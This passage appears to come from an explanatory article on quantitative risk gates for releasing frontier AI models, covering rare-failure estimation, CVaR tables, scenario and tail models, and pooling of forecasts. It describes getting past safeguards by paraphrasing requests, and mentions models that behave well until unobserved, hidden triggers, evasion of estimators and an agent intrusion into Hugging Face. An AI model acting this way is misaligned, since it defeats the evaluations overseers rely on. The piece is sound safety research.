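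Newer work on the same problem includes *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) and a forum post, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, that claims a 30-fold saving. Savings of this size help with moderately rare failures but not with the rarest. If one bad output among a billion queries could cause the $100bn loss, the hypothetical release needed 1.6 trillion clean test queries. With a 20-fold saving, it would still need 80 billion.

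### From one query to many

An accurate estimate for one query can be far off for similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests and found that the chance of a harmful answer could change by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective paraphrase. The pattern also appeared in ordinary sampling. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases.

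Attackers could therefore get past a model's safeguards by rewording a request a few times and asking repeatedly. The result also qualifies the earlier point that rewording a test scenario adds little evidence, because twenty paraphrases that all pass can still have very different elicitation probabilities. Measuring those probabilities can show evaluators which wordings are most dangerous.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether their estimates could predict the risk from unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is:

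1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The team split 7,725 paraphrases at random, using 30% for evaluation and 70% as the unseen queries. The predictions tracked the risk in those queries closely enough for the team to call the approximation reliable.

This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues used. The unseen group was only a little more than twice the size of the evaluation group, and the random split put paraphrases of nearly every request in both. The formula also cannot extrapolate. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however many queries users send. As Angell and colleagues suggest, a developer would need to combine the two methods, using importance sampling to measure the highest elicitation probabilities and the fitted line to extrapolate from them.

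Their method requires access to a model's weights, which a developer has but an outside evaluator may not. The team tested it only on short exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering. Extending it to an agent that works for hours would require simulating how users and other systems respond at each step, and errors in the simulation would carry over into the estimate.

### Estimating risk without finding a failure

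Importance sampling works only if some of the sampled answers are harmful. The fitted line doesn't always require harmful samples, since a developer can write a harmful answer in advance and compute its probability. But it does require test queries that resemble the dangerous ones. Both conditions may be impossible to meet for the failures that worry developers most, such as a model that behaves well until it sees convincing evidence that it is no longer being tested. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, wants to estimate the probability of such failures from a model's internal workings.

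The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate the probability that a model's action would cause large-scale harm. A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The method starts with a probability distribution over inputs, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, and approximates how each layer changes it. The final layers belong to a "catastrophe detector", a second network that outputs 1 if the model's action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the probability that the final distribution assigns to 1.

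Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of why this could beat sampling. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three independent conditions hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. A developer could estimate the separate probabilities with about three million samples, while observing all three conditions together would take about 10¹⁸.

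The estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If an unusual input that occurs once in a billion triggers all three, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to multiplying the failure rates of redundant safeguards in aircraft. The Alignment Research Center responds that its method should be able to determine from the network's structure whether the conditions are independent, rather than assuming they are. That is plausible in principle, but it requires an understanding of large networks that nobody has yet.

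The early results favoured sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods on very small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would output a particular token, a word or piece of a word, when its input came from a specified random distribution. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could use only as much computing power as about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

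In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the best method based on model internals recorded the activations just before the model's output and split each record into two parts. It treated the parts as independent and recombined them in every possible way, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which in this study searched for inputs likely to produce the rare token.

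The organisation still sees a reason to prefer methods that use a model's internals. If a program scrambles its input with a secure cryptographic hash function, finding an input that gives one chosen output is practically impossible, so importance sampling would fail. But anyone who knows how the function works can estimate that output's probability by treating the result as random. A hidden trigger in a model might be similarly hard to find.

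In 2025 the researchers moved to simpler networks and narrowed their aim to estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same computing power. Their main result so far appeared in May 2026 in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Their method tracks the mean, spread and finer features of the activations from layer to layer without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer.

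However, these networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs were drawn from a bell curve. A frontier model is trained, is vastly larger, and takes text written by people as input. It also feeds each word it generates back in before choosing the next, so an estimate for a long answer would have to follow the distribution across thousands of passes through the model. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result an early step.

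Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a longer-term plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small. This would put much more pressure on the estimate than using it once to decide whether to release a model, because training can lower the estimate either by making the model safer or by steering it towards failures that the estimator misses. The plan would therefore need an estimator that withstands this pressure. It would also need a reliable catastrophe detector, which the organisation concedes it doesn't know how to build.

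### What a factor of ten does to the gate

These methods matter for the release gate only if they narrow the range for p, the probability of the $100bn loss. Suppose the loss requires one kind of harmful answer, and the developer knows how often such an answer leads to the loss. While p is small, a tenfold error in the estimated chance of the answer causes a tenfold error in the estimate of p.

The table shows the effect of different errors in either direction from the best guess of 0.1%. As before, the $1bn loss has a probability of 1%, and the limit is $20bn.

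| Possible error in p | Range of p | Range of CVaR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.067% to 0.15% | $7.6bn to $15.9bn | Release |
| Factor of 2 | 0.05% to 0.2% | $6.0bn to $20.8bn | Restrict or hold |
| Factor of 10 | 0.01% to 1% | $2.0bn to $100bn | Restrict or hold |
| Factor of 50 | 0.002% to 5% | $1.2bn to $100bn | Restrict or hold |

If the estimate could be off by a factor of ten, the same evidence is compatible with a CVaR anywhere from a tenth of the limit to five times the limit. A developer that wants to release the model can defend the low figure against a critic who defends the high one. The range stops at $100bn only because a catastrophe with a 1% probability already fills the whole tail.

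A gate that allows for a tenfold error in the forecast would release the model only if the best guess for p were below about 0.019%, or 1 in 5,200, and would pause the release if it were above 1.9%. A best guess in the hundredfold range between them would leave the decision open. A forecast can therefore settle the decision when the risk is far from the limit. For example, if the best guess were 0.001%, CVaR would be $2.0bn even if the true p were ten times higher.

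The gate also needs an upper bound with a stated confidence, but Jones and colleagues provide a single forecast and leave uncertainty estimates to later work. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, so a developer that used one as an upper bound would have about 66% confidence in it instead of 95%. The developer could multiply every forecast by a safety factor large enough to have covered 95% of past cases, but that factor would probably have to exceed ten. If the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were too low as often as the rest, nearly 10% of all forecasts would be too low by more than that factor, twice the 5% that the gate allows. A safety factor derived from deployments of 90,000 queries might also be too small for a deployment of a billion.

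Errors in later steps compound the error in the forecast. If the developer's estimate of how often a harmful answer leads to the loss is also uncertain by a factor of ten, p could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. When a billion queries are almost certain to produce at least one harmful answer, what people do with such answers matters more than a forecast of whether one will appear.

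Forecasts that compare two sets of safeguards could identify a much better one more often than not, but they would be a weak basis for choosing between similar ones. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Jones and colleagues forecast which of two models would write the more dangerous test query for a fixed budget. Their forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

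Jones and colleagues also propose using the forecasts after release, when some of these problems are smaller. A developer that measures elicitation probabilities on real queries doesn't have to guess what users will ask, and it can refit the line as it collects more data. It could forecast the worst-query risk for the next month's traffic and restrict access if the forecast passed a level fixed in advance, before any user had received the harmful answer. This would work best for failures that gradually become more likely as more people use the model. It would give no warning of a trick that works the first time someone tries it.

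## How can the size of a catastrophe be estimated when none has been observed?

Even a perfect forecast of how often a model will give harmful answers would not estimate the resulting loss. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, though developers often treat them as its output. To estimate loss from a capability score, a developer has to work out who would use the capability, against whom, and how much damage would follow.

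### From capability to loss

A scenario risk model divides a catastrophe into steps and assigns each step a probability that assumes all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose both losses in the invented release come from criminals who use the model to attack a company that supplies software to many others.

| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model guide a criminal group through the attack? | 55% |
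| Attempt | If so, does a group get past the safeguards and try within the year? | 20% |
| Success | If a group tries, does it break in? | 10% |
| Spread | If it breaks in, does the attack reach the supplier's customers? | 1 in 11 |
| Harm | How much damage follows? | $1bn if contained, $100bn if it spreads |

The chance of a successful attack is 0.55 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.1%. One in 11 successful attacks spreads, so the $100bn loss has a probability of 0.1% and the $1bn loss has a probability of 1%, as before.

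A Monte Carlo simulation turns the steps into a loss distribution by simulating the year many times with random draws. In a million simulated years, about 1,000 have the $100bn loss and 10,000 have the $1bn loss, and the average loss in the worst 10,000 years is $10.9bn. Simulation becomes more useful than arithmetic when the risk model allows several attacks a year, each with its own range of possible damage.

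A million runs reduce the random error in CVaR to about $0.3bn, but they don't correct errors in the probabilities used. Evaluations mostly inform the capability step. The other steps depend on criminals, defenders and how companies share software. Doubling the table's probabilities of attempt, success and spread would raise CVaR to $80bn, and halving all three would lower it to $1.5bn.

These errors may well go in the same direction, in which case they would not partly cancel. A model that is more capable than its tests showed would attract more criminals and also help more of them to break in. Suppose the chance of an attempt is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, and the chance of success is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The averages are still 20% and 10%. But if the high values occur together and the low values occur together, the chance that a group both tries and succeeds averages 3.2%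 instead of 2%, and CVaR rises from $10.9bn to $16.8bn.

### A published model of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenario models. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state hackers. Each model has the same form:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

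The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The team took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 kinds of attacker activity.

The baseline figures assume that AI gives attackers no real help. They come from incident data, case studies and expert review. Experts then estimated how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task from either Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, or BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws.

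For ransomware attacks on small companies, the team recruited nine cybersecurity experts. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each figure, discussed their differences in a workshop, and then estimated again. With ten figures and five levels of task difficulty, one scenario can require 50 estimates from each expert. To avoid repeating this process for the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

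Expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the best benchmark scores of October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. It was generally even higher for a hypothetical model that could solve every task. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, and they disagreed mainly about quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack.

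Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the result even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the team fitted a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

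Reducing the highest value from $51m to $9m cuts the mean from $10m to $3m if the lowest value stays at $1m and the most likely value at $2m. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore reflect how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

A developer could not use these results directly in a CVaR gate. The simulation draws possible values of the *mean* annual damage, so the spread of its results reflects how unsure the experts are about that mean, not how much damage varies from year to year. If the experts knew the invented release's mean annual damage exactly, every draw would be $0.11bn and the average of the worst 1% of draws would also be $0.11bn, but CVaR would still be $10.9bn.

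To calculate a CVaR, the developer would have to add a second layer of simulation that draws attacks one at a time, including rare and very damaging ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail and that modelling it separately would improve their estimates. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities and that defenders don't respond with new protections. For a release gate, the developer would need to estimate how limits on access and new protections change the risk.

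### Scenario writers and underwriters

American terrorism insurers estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. In one official exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specify the corner, the amount of explosive, the wind and the area affected, and insurers estimate what they would pay for property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

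*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar process for frontier AI. One team writes a detailed catastrophe scenario. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely it is in a given period and how much it would cost. An agency adds these estimates to those for past events, publishes the result and commissions another scenario.

The detail helps underwriters see which losses to count and can reveal a point where someone could have prevented the disaster. Keeping the writers and underwriters separate is meant to stop a vivid story from inflating the estimated probability, since underwriters can give a frightening scenario a likelihood close to zero.

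The mathematical model treats catastrophes as sudden jumps in loss. Over a period t, the total is:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

A Poisson process models catastrophes as arriving at random at a constant average rate. In this model, a scenario with an annual rate λ and an average loss m adds λm to the expected annual loss. An analyst who considers only past events, but has a probability π of noticing the scenario anyway, underestimates the expected annual loss by (1 − π)λm on average. For a $100bn catastrophe with a rate of one in 1,000 years and a π of 30%, the average underestimate is $70m a year.

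This result shows what an analyst loses by ignoring a scenario that the underwriters have priced correctly, but not that underwriters can price such a scenario correctly. The basic model assumes that their errors average out to zero, although Carpenter and colleagues grant that imagined catastrophes offer no "reality check". They also find that if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, speculation could trigger an unjustified ban.

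The agency's summary is an expected loss, so it has the same limitation as the cyber models. A developer would do better to keep the underwriters' estimates for each scenario and simulate the total. It would also need to stop assuming that catastrophes arrive independently. Carpenter and colleagues expect real attacks to cluster after someone discovers a new method, and damage to a power grid to spread into financial markets. Suppose ten possible attacks each have a 1% annual chance and would cost $10bn. The expected annual loss is $1bn whether or not the attacks are linked. If they are independent, CVaR at the 99% level is about $14bn, but if one discovery sets off all ten, it is $100bn.

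They concede several other weaknesses:

- Writers may favour dramatic events, or ones that resemble what they already know.
- Published scenarios could give malicious people ideas.
- A misaligned AI system could avoid the actions people have prepared for and choose one that nobody has imagined. Keeping some scenarios secret would help against this, but would make it harder to pool knowledge.
- Some catastrophes will remain outside every list, and the model has no way of estimating them.

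The model also requires the average loss from a catastrophe to be finite. If it is infinite, CVaR may not exist.

### Fitting the tail from smaller incidents

If nobody has seen a $100bn loss, a developer might extrapolate from smaller ones. Extreme value theory supports this under fairly general conditions. Above a high enough threshold u, the amount by which losses exceed u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, which gives the chance of an excess larger than y as:

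(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ stretches the whole tail, while the shape ξ sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and very large losses are extremely unlikely. A higher ξ makes the tail heavier.

The effect of ξ on CVaR is clearest for a pure power law, the special case where σ = ξu. The loss at tail level β is then proportional to (1 − β)^(−ξ). Averaging this over every level from α to 1 gives:

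CVaR = VaR / (1 − ξ)

CVaR is therefore twice VaR at ξ = 0.5 and ten times VaR at ξ = 0.9. It is infinite when ξ is 1 or more, because losses then grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, give the general formula for any threshold. If s is the probability of exceeding u divided by 1 − α, and ξ is below 1 but not zero:

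CVaR ≈ u + [σ / (1 − ξ)] × [1 + (s^ξ − 1) / ξ]

Suppose losses from a release exceed $1bn in 5% of years and σ is also $1bn. At the 99% tail level, s is 5. The table shows how the measures depend on ξ.

| Shape ξ | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.6bn | $3.6bn |
| 0.5 | $3.5bn | $7.9bn |
| 0.8 | $4.3bn | $22.4bn |
| 0.9 | $4.6bn | $47.2bn |
| 1 | $5.0bn | Infinite |

VaR less than doubles over this range, so losses near the edge of the tail are a poor basis for estimating the average loss within it. CVaR exceeds the $20bn limit once ξ rises above about 0.78.

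A developer could rarely estimate ξ precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 0.78. With the standard maximum-likelihood method, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. If 100 such losses gave an estimate of 0.7, the 95% interval would run from about 0.37 to 1.03. With the other inputs fixed, CVaR could be anywhere from $6bn to infinity. The developer would need about 1,200 losses of more than $1bn each to bring the upper bound on ξ below 0.78 at 95% confidence.

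Lowering the threshold to $1m would provide more data, but the formula might no longer fit. Pérez Mendoza and Godin describe this trade-off and choose the threshold with a series of statistical tests. If no threshold passes, they use the plain sample estimate. They note that passing a test doesn't prove the distribution is right. In their simulations of financial hedging, strategies trained with the fitted tail lost less in extreme markets than strategies trained on the sample estimate. But market crashes have much in common with ordinary falls, whereas small AI-assisted frauds may reveal little about an engineered pandemic.

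Their method of estimating ξ would also be dangerous for a release gate. It uses the average excess Ȳ and the variance S² of the excesses:

estimated ξ = ½ × (1 − Ȳ²/S²)

This estimate of ξ can never reach 0.5, however heavy the true tail is, so a release could pass under this method even if its average loss is infinite. Pérez Mendoza and Godin state that the method applies only when ξ is below 0.5. A developer could not assume that ξ is this low for catastrophes.

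Real losses have a maximum, so CVaR is finite but depends on that maximum. For a pure power law with a VaR of $1bn and a ξ of 1.5, CVaR is about $63bn if the maximum loss is $10,000bn and about $137bn if it is $100,000bn. If the data do not rule out a ξ of 1 or more, the gate should treat the upper bound as above the limit unless the developer can defend a maximum loss. A sample average cannot reveal the problem, because the average of any finite set of recorded losses is finite.

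### When forecasters disagree

Without enough data, the developer has to ask forecasters for probabilities, and their answers may differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose one forecaster gives the $100bn loss a yearly probability of 1% and another gives 0.001%, while both accept the 1% chance of a $1bn loss. The geometric mean in the table is the square root of the product of the two forecasters' probabilities for the $100bn loss.

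| Rule for combining the forecasts | Probability used | CVaR | Within the $20bn limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5005% | $50.5bn | No |
| Geometric mean | 0.032% | $4.1bn | Yes |
| Take the higher forecast | 1% | $100bn | No |

The choice of rule decides the outcome, so the developer has to fix it before collecting forecasts, just as it fixes the tail level.

Averaging makes sense if one of the forecasters is right and nobody knows which. Murray and colleagues apply this approach by picking one expert at random for each run of their simulation and taking all of that run's figures from that person, which also preserves any links between the figures. The geometric mean instead treats one forecast as too high and the other as too low, with the true value about 32 times below the first and 32 times above the second.

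A single forecaster can sway the result under either rule. With averaging, one person who says 1% blocks the release unless at least five others say almost zero. With the geometric mean, one person who says exactly zero makes the combined probability zero, whatever the others say. A developer that chooses its own panel could exploit this, so an outside body should choose the forecasters, and the developer should publish the result under both rules.

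Evidence could narrow the disagreement between the two forecasters. If they start with equal weight, 144 independent years without the $100bn loss would reduce the weight on the higher forecast enough to bring the average within the limit. Developers can't wait that long, but they could score forecasters on more common events, such as attacks that cost more than $1m. However, skill at predicting those events may not carry over to catastrophes.

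Another option is to take the worst CVaR over a set of plausible distributions, as Löhr and colleagues do. Their set contains every distribution that explains the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. If "almost as well" means making the data at least 5% as likely as the best fit does, then for a record without failures the method keeps the same failure rates as the rule of three. After 1,000 years without a failure, the $100bn loss could still have a probability of 0.3%, and the worst CVaR would be about $31bn.

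With no data, every distribution stays in the set. The rule then means preparing for the worst possible outcome, so no model would ever be released, and, as Löhr and colleagues note, the tail level no longer matters. In their experiments, the method avoided catastrophic decisions while reducing average performance only slightly, but they had training data that ruled out most distributions.

If expert opinion defines the set, the most pessimistic expert can veto a release under the rule. Suppose the 0.001% forecast is right and the release would bring $2bn in benefits. Blocking it would forgo $2bn to avoid an expected loss of about $11m. That may be justified if the higher forecast is credible, so the important decision is which forecasts to admit. The developer could require each forecaster to submit a scenario with a probability for every step, and let outside reviewers exclude forecasts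 that contradict the evidence.

### Are numbers better than none?

Advocates of quantitative risk limits argue that explicit numbers are easier to challenge. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing their numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with a rating such as "moderate". Critics, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, object that a list of scenarios omits whatever nobody foresaw and that the numbers create false confidence.

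The cyber study offers some support for the advocates. Because its experts had to give numbers, the team could find three problems that verbal ratings would probably have hidden. One expert estimated a figure for AI-assisted attackers at a third of its value without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of task difficulty. Ranges that were too narrow also caused part of the fall in estimated espionage damage.

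But an estimate can pass this kind of consistency check and still be wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in real-world risk, so all nine experts could be far from the truth. The human and simulated experts disagreed mainly about quantities, which shows where more research is needed but not which group was closer.

The critics are right that scenarios can be missing. All nine cyber scenarios begin with a human attacker, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without one. This omission isn't a mistake in the study, which covers only misuse. But a developer that had used only those nine scenarios to model its losses would have given the incident a probability of zero.

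Leaving out a scenario can only lower CVaR, because adding a possible loss never reduces the average of the worst outcomes. So if the estimates for the listed scenarios are sound, their CVaR is a lower bound on the true figure. A result above the limit justifies a pause even if the list is incomplete, but a result below it justifies a release only if the developer also allows for the scenarios the list omits.

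The developer can at least state how much room it has left for catastrophes missing from its scenario list. The invented release has a CVaR of $10.9bn, which is $9.1bn under the limit. An unlisted $100bn catastrophe would use up that margin if its probability were about 1 in 1,100, and a $1,000bn one would do so at about 1 in 11,000. If the developer releases the model, it is assuming that unlisted catastrophes are rarer than this. It could check how many serious AI incidents in recent years were missing from the scenario lists of the time. That would give some idea of how often such lists omit serious incidents, but not of how bad an unlisted catastrophe could be.

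Numerical estimates can also create false confidence. A figure of $10.9bn looks precise, but two forecasters and the choice of pooling rule can move it from $4.1bn to $50.5bn. Leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove this uncertainty. Meta's framework uses verbal ratings and also excludes catastrophes that nobody can yet simulate. A developer that publishes the full range, the pooling rule and the assumed maximum loss gives critics more to check than one that only calls the risk acceptable.

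Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine estimated probabilities with fixed requirements that a system must meet whatever its estimated risk. They want the same for AI, but acknowledge that developers cannot yet give strong guarantees about models whose inner workings they don't understand.
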